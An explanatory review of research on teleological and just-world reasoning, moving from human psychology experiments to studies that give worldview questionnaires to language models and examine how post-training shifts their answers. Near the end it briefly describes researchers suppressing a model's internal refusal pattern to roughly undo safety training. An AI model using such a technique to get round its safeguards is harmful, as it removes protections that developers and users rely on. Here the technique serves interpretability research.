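# Teleological and Just-World Reasoning in Language Models

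## Two human tendencies: seeing purpose in events and justice in outcomes

Teleological reasoning means explaining things and events by the purpose they serve, and just-world reasoning means treating outcomes as deserved. Psychologists have studied both in people for decades. Both also matter for language models, the AI systems behind chatbots, because these systems learn from text people wrote, and people now ask them why things happen, who is to blame and what is likely to happen next.

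One misfortune can illustrate both tendencies. A drunk driver hits a university student, who loses the use of her legs. Three of her friends agree on the facts of the accident but explain it differently. One thinks she and the car reached the same crossing at the same moment by chance. Another thinks the accident was meant to happen, perhaps so that she would find a calling in helping others. A third suspects that she deserved it.

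The second friend has given a teleological explanation, which explains something by its purpose. Many such explanations are sound. A pen exists for writing because somebody made it for that purpose, and birds have wings for flying because flight helped their ancestors survive and breed. Teleological bias is the tendency to accept such explanations when there is no purpose, as in "rivers flow in order to reach the ocean". The third friend's remark fits a just-world belief, which holds that people generally get what they deserve and deserve what they get.

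A person can have one of these tendencies without the other. Someone may believe that a god or fate used the student's injury for a purpose unrelated to what she deserved. Many believers in karma think that good deeds bring good outcomes and bad deeds bring bad ones through a law of cause and effect, without anyone judging the deeds or intending the outcomes. Evidence that someone has one tendency is therefore not by itself evidence of the other.

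### Children and pointy rocks

Much of the evidence for a teleological bias comes from the psychologist Deborah Kelemen and her collaborators. *Why Are Rocks Pointy?* (Kelemen, 1999) compares two views of how children think about nature. The psychologist Frank Keil holds that from early on children, like adults, look for purposes only in artefacts and living things. The rival view, which Kelemen calls promiscuous teleology, is that young children see purposes nearly everywhere and stop only as they learn how natural processes work.

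In the first study, 48 American schoolchildren and 16 undergraduates looked at pictures of prehistoric animals and of nonliving things from their surroundings: a pointy rock, a still pond, a sand dune and a green stone. The experimenter asked, for example, why the rocks were so pointy, and offered one physical answer and one that gave a purpose. The physical answer was that bits of material had piled up over a long time. For half the participants, the purpose was to keep animals from sitting on the rocks and smashing them. For the other half, it was to give itchy animals something to scratch against. Participants picked the answer that made most sense to them. If they had guessed, they would have picked the purpose about half the time.

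Keil had earlier asked children why emeralds and plants are green, and the purpose answers he offered used phrases such as "it helps there be more of them". People normally use "help" when talking about living things, so this wording alone could have made children less likely to choose purposes for emeralds. Kelemen therefore used the neutral "so that" throughout.

The second study, with 64 new participants, added a short lesson before the questions. The experimenter explained in purely physical terms how clouds form and asked everyone to think like a scientist. The table shows how often each group chose a purpose for the nonliving things.

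| Group | Mean age in first study | First study | Second study, after the cloud lesson |
|---|---|---|---|
| First graders | 7 years 2 months | 71% | 68% |
| Second graders | 8 years 3 months | 75% | 72% |
| Fourth graders | 10 years 4 months | 57% | 44% |
| Undergraduates | not given | 11% | 11% |

The standard in these studies is the scientific account of how rocks and dunes form. The adults did well by that standard. In the first study, 11 of the 16 adults never chose a purpose for a nonliving thing, while 15 of the 16 second graders chose one at least twice. The lesson made no statistically significant difference, although the fourth graders' answers fell to the level of guessing.

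It is less clear what the children's answers reveal about their thinking. Kelemen doubted that they were playing make-believe, because the answers hardly changed when the task was openly about science. That left two explanations. Children may give a purpose only when someone asks them "why" and they know no better answer, and otherwise treat rocks as plain physical objects. Or they may really think of natural things as designed, so that a river too dirty to drink from seems as broken as a refrigerator that no longer cools. Kelemen left the choice between these explanations to later research.

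*Teleological reasoning about nature*, by ojalehto, Waxman and Medin, offers a third reading, which disputes the standard itself. It argues that a sentence such as "clouds are for raining" may express a relation between living things and their surroundings rather than a belief in design. From a bird's point of view, pine trees provide homes, and birds spread pine seeds and eat harmful insects. The Menominee and the Itza' Maya, Indigenous peoples with great ecological expertise, often talk about nature in this way. This reading fits the fourth graders in Kelemen's first study, who preferred purposes that served other animals (69%) to purposes that served the rock or sand itself (44%). It fits the first graders less well, since they leaned the other way. Either way, scoring should not treat a person's or a model's agreement that trees provide homes for birds as a claim that someone planned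 the trees.

### Adults under time pressure

Educated adults reject most purpose-based explanations of nature when they have time to think. Kelemen and a co-author tested whether adults still tend to see purpose in nature when rushed. Undergraduates judged sentences as good or bad explanations under a tight deadline, a looser one or none. Those with a deadline accepted significantly more of the purpose-based explanations that science doesn't support than those without one, but made no more errors on the control sentences.

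Time pressure is informative only if rejecting an appealing but wrong answer takes a moment of reflection. A deadline removes that moment, so people give their first response. The control sentences are meant to rule out another explanation, that people in a hurry make more mistakes of every kind.

Kelemen, Rottman and Seston (2012), in *Professional physical scientists display tenacious teleological tendencies*, applied the method to 80 physical scientists from leading American universities, whose training gave them reason to reject purpose-based explanations. According to Bostonia, Boston University's magazine, participants judged 100 one-sentence explanations, of which 30 were purpose-based test sentences such as "Trees produce oxygen so that animals can breathe" and 70 were controls. Some had 3.2 seconds for each sentence and others had no time limit. Jarrett (2012), in *The unscientific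 thinking that forever lingers in the minds of physics professors*, reports that the hurried scientists accepted 29% of the purpose-based sentences and the unhurried ones 15%. Across both conditions the scientists accepted about 22%, compared with roughly 50% in groups of students and members of the public. In a follow-up, humanities scholars did no worse than the scientists. Long education of any kind seems to reduce the tendency, with training in physics or chemistry adding little.

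Later experiments seriously challenge the inference from speed to a hidden belief. In *Does speeded decision-making reveal tacit teleological tendencies?*, Roberts, Handley and Polito repeated the procedure with 273 people online and 250 undergraduates, and compared the purpose sentences with plainly false control sentences, such as "people smoke cigarettes in order to get lung cancer". In the online sample, the deadline cut accuracy from 62% to 45% on the purpose sentences and from 95% to 86% on the controls. The drop in percentage points was larger for the purpose sentences, but people varied far less in their answers to the controls. Relative to that variation, the drop was larger for the controls (1.03 standard deviations against 0.79). The undergraduates showed the same pattern. Time pressure may simply make people more likely to call a false sentence true.

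Which drop is larger therefore depends on the scale, and neither scale is obviously right when the controls start so close to perfect. Response times avoid this problem. If rejecting a purpose takes extra reflection, it should take longer than accepting one, but people without a deadline needed about 4.5 seconds to reject a purpose sentence and 4.4 seconds to accept one, a difference well within chance. Roberts and colleagues suggest that educated adults may have both explanations, the purpose and the mechanism, readily available, with neither suppressed. These results cast doubt on the idea that adults suppress a default preference for purpose, but not on the children's preference or the finding that many adults accept unwarranted purposes even without a time limit.

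The evidence is stronger on who accepts such explanations. In three large online studies, Roberts, Handley and Polito (2021), in *The design stance, intentional stance, and teleological beliefs*, found that anthropomorphism (the habit of treating nonhuman things as if they had minds) and belief in supernatural agents independently predicted acceptance. People who were good at resisting tempting wrong answers to simple puzzles accepted fewer of these explanations. Roberts's (2024) doctoral thesis, *Teleological beliefs about biological and nonbiological natural entities*, treats belief that nature is the work of a designer and belief that nature itself acts with intentions as two separate reasons for accepting the same statements. The individual correlations were modest, however. In the online sample of the time-pressure experiments, anthropomorphism and belief in God each correlated with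 acceptance at about 0.2, and among the undergraduates the correlation with belief in God was too weak to distinguish from zero. Acceptance also depends partly on the explanation itself, since Liquin and Lombrozo (2018) argue that a purpose is more convincing when a thing's structure fits it.

### Reactions to an innocent victim

Research on just-world belief began with a different question, which was why observers sometimes turn against people who suffer through no fault of their own. Lerner and Simmons (1966), in *Observer's Reaction to the "Innocent Victim"*, proposed that people need to believe their own efforts will be rewarded, because they would have little reason to act if they thought rewards and punishments were random. This belief is comforting only if everyone gets what they deserve, so another person's undeserved suffering threatens it. Observers who cannot end the suffering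 can still remove the threat by deciding that the victim deserved it.

The theory also predicts that observers will prefer to find fault with what the victim did, because they can control their own conduct. They should criticise the victim's character only when they can find no fault with the victim's conduct. Psychologists call this second reaction derogation and distinguish it from victim blaming, which means assigning a victim more responsibility than the victim's conduct warrants.

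To test this, Lerner and Simmons needed a victim whose conduct was beyond reproach. They told female undergraduates that they would watch another student in a learning experiment and look for signs of emotion. On a ten-minute videotape, the other student tried to memorise pairs of nonsense syllables and reacted with pain to what looked like severe electric shocks for her mistakes. She was an actor and received no shocks. The 72 observers whose data the researchers analysed then heard one of six accounts of the situation:

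- The experiment was half over and a second session would follow.
- The observers could vote on what happened next, and learned that the victim would now earn money instead.
- The observers voted in the same way but did not learn the result before rating her.
- The experiment was over.
- The tape was an old one, and the observers had met the victim and seen that she was fine.
- The victim had wanted to refuse, and had agreed to the shocks only so that the observers would get their course credit.

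Everyone then rated the victim on 15 scales, such as likable to unlikable. To adjust for how generously each observer rated people, the researchers subtracted her earlier rating of herself from her rating of the victim. Observers thought less of the victim when they expected her suffering to continue and could do nothing about it. They thought least of her when she was suffering for their sake.

The martyr's low ratings are the most telling result, because ordinary sympathy, or admiration for her sacrifice, would have raised them. Since the suffering on the tape was alike across conditions, a lower opinion of the victim could not rest on anything she had done during the session. The comparison also did not require observers to state whether they believed the world is just. The groups were small, though, with only nine observers in the martyr condition.

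Lerner developed the idea into a general theory, published as a book in 1980, that people are motivated to see the world as just and reinterpret misfortune to protect that view. *Victim blaming and belief in karma* (White and Willard, 2024) summarises later research as distinguishing two main ways people do this, derogation and distancing. In distancing, observers see the victim as unlike themselves and so conclude that their own lives still follow fair rules.

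Later experiments have not always reproduced the effect. *Victims, Vignettes, and Videos* (Dawtry, Callan and colleagues, 2020), the first meta-analysis of victim derogation, combined 55 results and found that derogation was stronger when the situation had more emotional force because it was real or vivid. Short written stories, the cheapest and most common method, may therefore understate the effect. In PsyPost's *New study suggests 5 decades worth of psychology research on victim derogation*, the researcher Ash said that when participants watched upsetting videos instead of reading stories, their scores for just-world belief had no effect on how they treated the victim. The two findings are compatible, because vivid suffering may increase derogation even if these scores do not predict who will derogate. But Ash's result counts against Lerner's theory that a need for justice drives the reaction,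 or at least against the questionnaires as a measure of that need.

### Karma and immanent justice

Suppose the third friend explains the accident by saying that the student cheated in an exam last year. This explanation relies on immanent justice, the idea that an earlier misdeed caused a misfortune to which it has no physical connection. Saying that she crossed without looking is different because, even if it is false or unkind, it gives a possible cause.

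Karma is a developed religious form of just-world belief. Because the misdeed may lie in the distant past or in a previous life, a believer can regard even a young child's suffering as deserved. But White and Willard point out that kindness to the unfortunate also earns good karma, so reminding people of karma might soften their judgments of victims instead of hardening them.

The experiment included 831 people: 317 Hindus in India, 311 Buddhists in Singapore and 203 Americans who said they believed in karma. Participants read about an apparently innocent victim, such as a student paralysed by a drunk driver or a child who lost both arms at an unprotected building site. They rated the victim's character, the victim's responsibility and how similar the victim was to themselves. They were then told to think about karma and rated a new victim. Participants attributed more negative traits to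 the second victim than to the first, and the Americans also saw the second victim as less like themselves. Stronger believers in karma held victims more responsible and therefore rated them more harshly.

One weakness is that the karma instruction always came second, so repetition could account for some of the change. Another is that belief in karma correlates only moderately with general belief in a just world, and many people hold one without much of the other.

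### What people say and how they judge

Caplan (2019), an economist, doubts that the just-world tendency is common at all. In three Twitter polls, almost nobody called the victim of a typical American crime even somewhat blameworthy, and almost everybody blamed the perpetrator. Only 3% chose "very just" when asked how just the world is, and those who thought it unjust outnumbered the others by more than two to one. Caplan conceded that the respondents were not typical, but expected a national sample to answer similarly.

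Several readers replied that the polls used the wrong kind of question. The words "victim" and "perpetrator" already imply who is at fault, and "typical crime" gives respondents no specific case to react to. People who would never blame victims in general may still tell a particular car owner that the break-in was to be expected, given where the car was. These readers argued that just-world belief appears in reactions to specific cases, which is where Lerner and Simmons had looked for it from the beginning.

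In *Derogating innocent victims*, Dawtry, Callan and colleagues (2023) found that people's expressed feelings towards victims followed social norms against speaking ill of them. Participants judged victims' character more harshly on relative measures than on absolute ones. Politeness may be one reason for this gap, since a comparison lets people show a low opinion of a victim without openly insulting them.

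However, if no denial counts against the belief, as this reply implies, a determined researcher can find it in anyone. Another of Caplan's readers pointed out that this often happens when advice on how to avoid a crime is taken as blame, although identifying a cause is not the same as assigning blame. A person's judgment of a case is good evidence of the belief only when there is a way to establish what a fair judgment would be. Lerner and Simmons did this by changing the observers' situation while keeping the victim's conduct the same. Other experiments change who the victim is, or only how badly things turned out.

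People's stated beliefs about purpose can also differ from their judgments of particular cases. Physicists who would deny in a seminar that nature has aims still accept some sentences implying that it does, and they accept more of them when they have to answer quickly. Neither measure is the true one, since stated beliefs show what people will defend in argument, while judgments of cases are closer to how a jury, an employer or a friend applies those beliefs.

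### What "belief" and "bias" mean for a language model

A language model is a program that calculates how likely each possible next word, or piece of a word, is to follow a given text. In pretraining, the first stage of building one, developers adjust the model's internal numbers until it predicts a vast collection of text well. The resulting pretrained model, or base model, continues a text much as the writers of similar texts might have. Its training material can include sermons on providence, geology textbooks, gossip about victims, and essays against victim blaming.

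Developers then post-train the base model to be a helpful and harmless assistant, using examples of good answers and ratings of the model's own answers. A company that builds a product on the model can add a system prompt, which gives the model standing instructions before the user's first message. Many models also have a reasoning mode, in which they write out intermediate steps before answering. Any of these can change a model's answers about purpose or about what people deserve, so a result for one version and setting may not hold for another.

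Philosophers disagree about whether a language model believes anything, but the measurements do not depend on the answer. For testing purposes, a model has a stated just-world belief if it keeps agreeing that people get what they deserve when the question is reworded and asked on different occasions. Its judgments of particular victims are a separate set of answers, and post-training gives a reason to expect them to differ from the stated belief. Developers can teach a model to disown an unpopular opinion more easily than they can check every case in which that opinion might affect its judgment.

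"Bias" here means a systematic departure from a standard, and anyone who claims a bias must name the standard. It may be the known facts, the rules of probability, or consistency between two cases that differ only in a detail that should not matter. The average person's answer is not a suitable standard, because the scientists Kelemen studied would then count as biased for accepting fewer than half as many unwarranted purpose-based explanations as the public did.

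The explanations for these tendencies in humans may not apply to language models. Lerner's observers were protecting their sense that effort is rewarded. A model could judge a victim just as harshly without any such need, because many writers in its training text did so. Switching off a model's reasoning mode is only loosely comparable to the deadline experiments. It removes the written steps, but it does not show that the quicker answer is the model's "real" view. Roberts and colleagues found that this inference is shaky even for people.

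## What models answer when asked whether the world is purposeful or fair

The most direct way to learn a model's stated beliefs about purpose and justice is to give it a questionnaire that psychologists wrote for people. Lopez-Sola, Chandaria and Laukkonen (2026), in *Worldviews in Large Language Models*, gave two such questionnaires to eight models from six companies: Claude Sonnet 4.5, Claude Opus 5, GPT-4.1 nano, GPT-5.6 Sol, Gemini 3.1 Flash Lite, Grok 4.3, DeepSeek V4 Flash and Qwen3 235B. One measures belief in a purposeful world, and the models' answers can be compared with those of 5,171 people. The other includes questions about fairness but has no human norms.

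### The two questionnaires

The first questionnaire, the PI-18 (Primals Inventory), measures primal world beliefs, which are very general beliefs about the world, such as that it is safe or that events are intended. Clifton and Yaden developed it in *Brief Measures of the Four Highest-Order Primal World Beliefs* as a short alternative to a 99-statement inventory. Respondents rate 18 statements on a six-point scale from "strongly disagree" to "strongly agree". Their answers give scores for how Safe, Enticing (interesting and beautiful) and Alive they consider the world, plus an overall score called Good.

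The Alive scale is the one relevant to teleological thinking. It measures whether respondents see the world as animate and intentional (high scores) or mechanical and indifferent (low scores). One of its five statements is "Everything happens for a reason and on purpose".

The PI-18 has no statement about what people deserve, so a low Alive score on it is not evidence about just-world belief. The 99-statement version has a separate Just scale, which includes the claim that the world is "a place where we get what we deserve" (Clifton, 2021, *Primals Inventories Administration Instructions*).

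The second questionnaire, which Lopez-Sola and colleagues based on a scheme by the psychologist Mark Koltko-Rivera, covers that gap with 42 multiple-choice questions and 119 answer options in all. One question concerns fortune and misfortune in the world, including disease and natural disasters. Respondents choose whether these are "ultimately deserved or balanced", whether suffering "falls disproportionately on the undeserving", or whether fortune and misfortune "follow no moral pattern". Two more questions offer a similar choice between just, unjust and random, one for everyday dealings between people and one for political and economic systems. Another question is whether the universe is random or shows "purposeful design or direction".

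Each model answered each questionnaire ten times because its answers vary somewhat between attempts. The researchers sent every item in a separate request that did not include the model's earlier answers. On the PI-18, the model could reply only with one of the six agreement phrases. On the second questionnaire, it chose from a set of options and gave a brief reason. For that questionnaire, the researchers reshuffled the options each time and switched off reasoning modes.

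### Scoring the Alive scale

"Strongly disagree" scores 0 points and "strongly agree" scores 5. For one of the five statements, "Events seem to lack any cosmic or bigger purpose", agreeing should lower the score, so researchers subtract the answer from 5. The Alive score is the average of the five results. The table shows an example with invented answers.

| Statement, shortened | Invented answer | Points for the answer | Item score |
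|---|---|---|---|
| Events often seem to happen to help me | Disagree | 1 | 1 |
| What happens is meant to happen | Disagree | 1 | 1 |
| Events lack any bigger purpose (reversed) | Agree | 4 | 1 |
| The universe needs me for something | Strongly disagree | 0 | 0 |
| Everything happens on purpose | Disagree | 1 | 1 |

The item scores add up to 4, and dividing by 5 gives an Alive score of 0.8. The comparison sample averaged 3.01, which corresponds to "slightly agree", with a standard deviation of 1.15. The invented respondent's score is 2.21 points, or about 1.9 standard deviations, below that average. If human scores followed a bell curve, about 3% of people would score lower.

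### Models profess less belief in purpose than people do

As a group, the eight models scored below the human average on all four scales. The gap was largest on Alive and smallest on Enticing. Lopez-Sola and colleagues present the models' scores in charts without printed numbers, so the ranking is clearer than the exact size of the gaps. DeepSeek V4 Flash had the lowest Alive score and Qwen3 235B the highest. The models also differed from one another less than people do.

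Lopez-Sola and colleagues describe the models' shared worldview as "darker" than that of people. The word fits the low scores on Good and Safe, but it describes a low score on Alive poorly, since a world without purposes need not be bad. Claude Opus 5 came close to the human average on Good, Safe and Enticing but did not stand out from the other models on Alive. All eight models also chose the optimistic option when asked whether human life is worth affirming on balance. A comparison of one Llama model before and after post-training suggests that post-training contributes to the low scores, including the low score on Alive.

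Science explains floods and tumours without reference to any purpose, so a model that rejects "Everything happens for a reason and on purpose" agrees with the scientific account. Many religious people would say that a natural cause can also serve a divine purpose, and no experiment settles whether it does. The low scores count against the simple prediction that models trained on human writing will profess as much belief in purpose as people do.

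However, two of the Alive scale's five statements are about "me", which makes a model's score hard to interpret. A person who denies that the universe needs them is expressing a view of their place in the world. A model might deny it because developers trained it to make modest claims about itself, or because the statement makes little sense for a computer program. Either reason would lower its score without showing whether it sees purpose in events. Scores for individual statements would help separate these possibilities, but the published comparison is between whole scales.

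The 99-statement inventory would give a cleaner test because it has both the Just scale and an Intentional scale, which covers whether events serve a purpose. In *Social Priors*, Kumar, Eilender and Anderson (2026) gave this version to Qwen3-32B, a smaller model, and charted all 26 scales. However, they were studying how additional training changes a model's view of people, and they mainly discuss the Good and Safe scales.

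### Unjust institutions and undeserved misfortune

On the second questionnaire, all eight models agreed that political and economic systems are unjust. They rejected the option that such systems "generally produce fair outcomes and reward merit", which is close to applying the just-world belief that Lerner described in humans to institutions.

It is harder to tell whether the models' answers differ from those of actual people, because there are no human norms showing how many people would choose the same option. Most respondents to Caplan's Twitter poll also thought the world unjust. None of the question's three options suits someone who thinks that some systems are fair and others are not, or that most are partly fair, so unanimous answers can hide a moderate view. A model that considers the economy unfair could also still blame a particular person for being poor.

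The questions about fortune and the cosmos bear more directly on whether models see the world as purposeful or fair, but the results for both are available only as charts of how often models chose each option. Neither question appears in the article's written summary of the answers that all eight models shared, or among the five topics on which the models differed most. This suggests that the models disagreed somewhat on both questions but were not deeply split.

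When the researchers told models to answer as a philosopher, two of the answers about fortune, "random" and "unjust", were among the five options whose popularity changed most. The models may therefore have chosen mainly between those two and rarely chosen "just", but this is an inference from which options changed, and it does not give a percentage for any of them.

Someone who answers "random" denies any link between what people deserve and what happens to them, while someone who answers "unjust" affirms a link that runs the wrong way, with more suffering falling on people who don't deserve it. Taken literally, "unjust" also implies a moral pattern in earthquakes. But a respondent might choose it for a more ordinary reason, such as that poor people often suffer more from disease and disaster through no fault of their own. An answer of "unjust" could therefore express a belief about either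 cosmic fairness or inequality.

The answers also do not amount to a uniformly scientific outlook. The five topics on which the models disagreed most included whether morality has a source beyond humanity and whether prayer, ritual or magic can bring about change. The models were unanimous on 53 of the 119 options, but this count includes options that no model ever chose.

### Forced choices, wording and the human sample

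Both questionnaires force a choice. The PI-18 has no "don't know" or neutral option, and its instructions are to go with what "initially feels true" and not to overthink. This is a reasonable way to measure people's intuitive beliefs, but a model asked the same question in an ordinary conversation might explain several views and endorse none. The questionnaire shows which answer a model picks when it has to choose, but not whether it would offer that opinion unprompted.

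Earlier research gave reason to doubt that models had stable answers at all. *You don't need a personality test to know these models are unreliable* (Shu, Zhang and colleagues, 2023) tested 17 models of the time on 39 psychological questionnaires, including a scale of belief in an unjust world. Ending the prompt with a question mark instead of a colon should not change the answers, but the models that could be compared kept only 60% of theirs on average, and GPT-4 kept 88%. Most models also failed to reverse their answers consistently when the researchers reversed a statement's meaning.

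The newer models did much better on a similar check. Lopez-Sola and colleagues reworded all 18 PI-18 statements and ran the questionnaire another ten times with each model. For example, the statement about everything happening for a reason now ended "and by design". The 32 average scores (four scales for each of eight models) hardly changed: original and reworded scores correlated at 0.99 and differed by 0.15 points on average.

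The 0.15-point difference is more informative than the correlation. Every model scored highest on Enticing, and such differences between scales would produce a high correlation even if the models' ranking within each scale changed. A difference of 0.15 points is small compared with the human standard deviation of 1.15 on Alive, so the exact wording probably does not explain why models score so far below people. Wording could still matter when comparing two models with similar scores.

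The rewording also left the instructions, the answer phrases and the direction of each statement unchanged. Direction matters particularly for the Alive scale, because agreeing with four of its five statements raises the score. People tend to agree with survey statements regardless of content, but Braun (2025), in *Acquiescence Bias in Large Language Models*, found a different pattern in five models that answered questions about English legal texts. When he changed a neutral choice between two labels into a yes-or-no question, the models gave the answer equivalent to "no" between 31% and 203% more often. Most leaned towards "no" even when that meant agreeing.

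A similar habit could produce a low Alive score even if the model held no belief about the matter. A model that answered "disagree" to all 18 statements regardless of content would score 1 on four Alive statements and 4 on the reversed one, averaging 1.6, which is 1.2 standard deviations below the human mean.

But a habit of disagreeing with every statement would also affect the other scales. Enticing has four statements in one direction and three in the other, so the model would score about 2.3, far below the human average of 3.83. Safe has three of each, so the model would score 2.5, not far below the human average of 2.88. Enticing would then show the largest gap in points, and Safe would be the model's highest score. The real models showed the smallest gap on Enticing, and all of them scored highest there. Blanket disagreement cannot explain that pattern, although a milder tendency to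 disagree might exaggerate the gap on Alive.

The human sample also has weaknesses. The 5,171 people chose to take part, and most were English speakers in the United States. For *PRIMEX*, Koncel-Kedziorski, Joshi and Paek (2025) gave the PI-18 to 858 US residents recruited by a research firm. Those who completed the Alive statements averaged 2.66, with a standard deviation of 1.10, and the researchers cite an earlier US average of 2.8. The invented score of 0.8 would be 1.7 standard deviations below the mean of the *PRIMEX* sample, instead of 1.9.

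The choice of sample therefore makes only a modest difference on Alive. The difference is larger on Safe, where the PRIMEX respondents averaged 2.50 and the larger sample 2.88. Some of the models' apparent tendency to rate the world as dangerous may come from comparing them with unusually trusting people.

In PRIMEX, people with higher Alive scores tended to give God a larger role in the development of human life (a correlation of 0.32). If that relationship holds elsewhere, a sample from a less religious country would probably score even closer to the models on Alive.

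### Stated answers as predictors of behaviour

A model's answers may not predict its behavior, even when they are stable and well measured. For *An LLM-Native Psychometric Instrument Reveals a Self-Report–Behavior Gap Across 25 Models*, Contreras (2026) wrote 300 questions about how AI models behave, such as how readily they refuse requests, and asked each of 25 models every question 30 times. The models described themselves very consistently. Contreras then had 151 people rate samples of the models' responses to ordinary requests.

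The self-descriptions and the human ratings correlated at only 0.09 on average, though the correlation for wordiness was 0.40. Claude Opus 4.6, for example, described itself as far less guarded than the average model, while people rated it slightly more guarded than average. The human ratings correlated at 0.51 with those of a panel of AI judges, so the raters were not simply guessing. The PI-18 answers may therefore not predict behaviour, even though they were consistent over ten rounds.

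One possible reason is that such questions are too general. Kocielnik, Han and colleagues (2026), in *Rethinking Psychometric Evaluation of LLMs*, tested this with 11 models on four tasks measuring risk-taking, honesty, sycophancy (agreeing with the user at the expense of accuracy) and implicit bias. They compared broad personality statements with statements about the specific task, such as an intention to turn over cards carefully in a card game. When the questions and the task were in the same conversation, the specific statements correlated with behaviour at about 0.40, excluding the implicit bias task, while the broad ones predicted almost nothing.

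Much of this link depended on the model having its earlier answers in context. When the researchers put the questions and the task in separate conversations, the link disappeared for sycophancy and remained only for behaviour that depended little on the immediate prompt, such as implicit bias.

In the implicit bias study, the more strongly models stated an intention to sort people and words without bias, the more stereotyped their answers were within the same conversation (a correlation of −0.59). A model's assurance that it does not blame victims might similarly be uninformative, or even predict more blame, but the study did not test this.

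Kumar and colleagues found a milder mismatch between models' answers to a trust questionnaire and their behavior in a game where a model can send money to a stranger, who may return some. They trained one copy of Qwen3-32B on documents portraying AI users as exploitative and another on documents portraying them as helpful to others. The first copy reported less trust than the second and, consistent with that, sent less money. But it still sent strangers more than the original model did, despite its low trust score.

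None of these three studies tested whether teleological or just-world beliefs predict behaviour. They are still relevant because stated answers predicted behaviour worst when they concerned something as broad as a personality trait and were not given just before the behaviour. A statement such as "people get what they deserve" is that broad, and users rarely put it to a model just before asking about a particular misfortune. The low Alive scores and the rejection of just institutions are therefore good evidence of what models say when asked in general terms, but weak evidence of how they will explain an accident or judge the person it happened to.

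### Using models to simulate people's just-world beliefs

Some researchers use models as stand-ins for people, asking a model to answer a survey as a person of a given age, income or political outlook would. This differs from asking for the model's own view, but researchers have to make many of the same choices. In *The threat of analytic flexibility in using large language models*, Cummins (2025) showed how much those choices can affect results, using a just-world belief scale as one of two test cases.

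Cummins started with 85 people who had completed a six-statement just-world scale and rated their gut feelings towards African Americans and European Americans. Nine models then predicted each person's answers. Cummins varied how much randomness or reasoning effort to allow, how much information the models received about the person, and whether they received the questions together, by scale or one at a time. This produced 252 combinations of model and settings, any of which a researcher might reasonably have chosen.

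Among the real people, just-world belief and the difference in gut feelings between the two groups correlated at 0.26. Among the simulated people, the correlation ranged from −0.40 to 0.78, so a researcher could have reported a strong positive relationship, no relationship or a negative one, depending on the settings. With GPT-3.5, changing only the randomness setting gave correlations of 0.17 at 0, 0.00 at 0.5, 0.24 at 1 and −0.18 at 1.5.

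The simulations were also poor at identifying who believed in a just world. The correlation between people's real and predicted just-world scores ranged from −0.24 to 0.40, though it tended to be higher when the model had more information about each person. The distribution of simulated scores also differed from the human one. On a scale from 6 to 36, making the two distributions match would have meant moving each simulated score by nearly 6 points on average, compared with about 1.5 points for two random halves of the human sample. This measure does not show whether the models overstated or understated people's belief in a just world.

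With only 85 people in the sample, the human correlation is uncertain, and plausible values range from 0.05 to 0.45. When Cummins split the people into halves and used one half to estimate the other's correlation, the typical error was 0.24. The simulations did almost as well, with a typical error of 0.26. However, the configuration that most often beat the human halves had no information about the individuals it was supposed to imitate. Settings that ranked people more accurately on just-world belief also tended to be worse at estimating the correlation, so no single configuration was best.

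The problem extends beyond these two scales. Cummins also repeated part of a widely cited 2023 study of simulated survey respondents, using 66 alternative settings. The match between the human and simulated patterns of association ranged from 0.23 to 0.84.

Lopez-Sola and colleagues tested how rewording the PI-18 affected the eight models' own answers, but they did not systematically vary the randomness setting or compare presenting statements separately with presenting the whole questionnaire at once. The people in the comparison sample could see all 18 statements on one page and keep their answers consistent, while the models received each statement separately.

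## How training and conversation change those answers

Models may score low on belief in a purposeful world because the text they learn from expresses less belief in purpose than the average person holds, or because later training lowers their scores. To compare these explanations, Lopez-Sola and colleagues gave the PI-18 to the base and post-trained versions of Meta's Llama 3.1 70B.

The base model's Good, Safe and Alive scores fell inside the human range, and its Enticing score fell just below it. The post-trained version scored significantly lower on Good, Safe and Alive, which put it below the human range and close to the eight assistants in the main study. The two versions did not differ on Enticing. In this model at least, training on human text alone did not produce a low Alive score.

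### What one before-and-after comparison can show

In post-training, Meta first trained the model on examples of good answers. It also had the model write several answers to a question and kept those that a second model, trained on human preferences, scored highest. Finally, it adjusted the model to favour the better answer in each of many pairs. The process included safety training. The researchers tested the model only before and after post-training, so any one or combination of these steps could have lowered the scores.

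Lopez-Sola and colleagues suggest that harmlessness training may be responsible, because a model that learns to anticipate harm in many kinds of request may come to describe the world as less safe and less good. This would explain the drop on Safe and Good better than the drop on Alive, since expecting harm is not an obvious reason to deny that events have a purpose. Training a model to make modest claims about itself, or to prefer scientific explanations, could lower Alive more directly. Researchers could test these ideas by comparing copies of a model that its developer released after each stage of training. They could also train one copy only on preferences about helpfulness and another only on preferences about harmlessness.

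The base model's score should also be interpreted carefully. Base models have no chat format, so the researchers presented each statement in a plain transcript. They ran the questionnaire 20 times instead of 10 because the base model's answers varied more between runs than the post-trained version's.

Averaging inconsistent answers tends to give a score near the middle of the scale. A model that picked among the six agreement phrases at random would average 2.5 on every scale. If the human range means one standard deviation either side of the human average, it runs from 1.86 to 4.16 on Alive and from 1.97 to 3.79 on Safe, so random answers would fall inside both. They would fall slightly below the range on Good and well below it on Enticing. The base model scored higher than random answers would on Good and Enticing, so it was probably not answering purely at random. But we can't tell from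 its Alive score alone whether it had a humanlike belief in purpose or was answering inconsistently. Post-training may have made the model's answers consistent without removing any earlier belief.

### Attributing minds and believing in the supernatural

Training a model not to claim consciousness might also change what it says about other minds. In *Inducing language models to assert their own consciousness restores human beliefs*, Kim, Street and colleagues (2026) tested this idea on three small post-trained models: Llama-3-8B, Gemma-2-2B and Gemma-2-9B. The models gave ratings from 0 to 10 on questions such as whether a cheetah experiences emotions or the ocean has consciousness. A sample of 500 US residents had answered most of the same questions in 2023.

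The researchers then altered the models' internal activity in two ways. One change suppressed a pattern that accompanies refusals of harmful requests, as a rough way of undoing safety training. The other strengthened a pattern that accompanies claims to be conscious. The table shows the average ratings across the three models.

| What the models rated | Unaltered models | Refusal pattern suppressed | Consciousness pattern strengthened | People |
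|---|---|---|---|---|
| The model itself | 2.17 | 4.77 | 7.04 | not asked |
| Chatbots | 2.41 | 4.39 | 6.95 | 2.57 |
| Other technology | 1.88 | 3.66 | 6.82 | 1.86 |
| Mountains, oceans, trees and wind | 2.26 | 4.33 | 6.99 | 2.36 |
| Animals | 4.04 | 5.59 | 7.54 | 6.25 |
| Humans | 7.00 | 7.57 | 7.11 | not asked |

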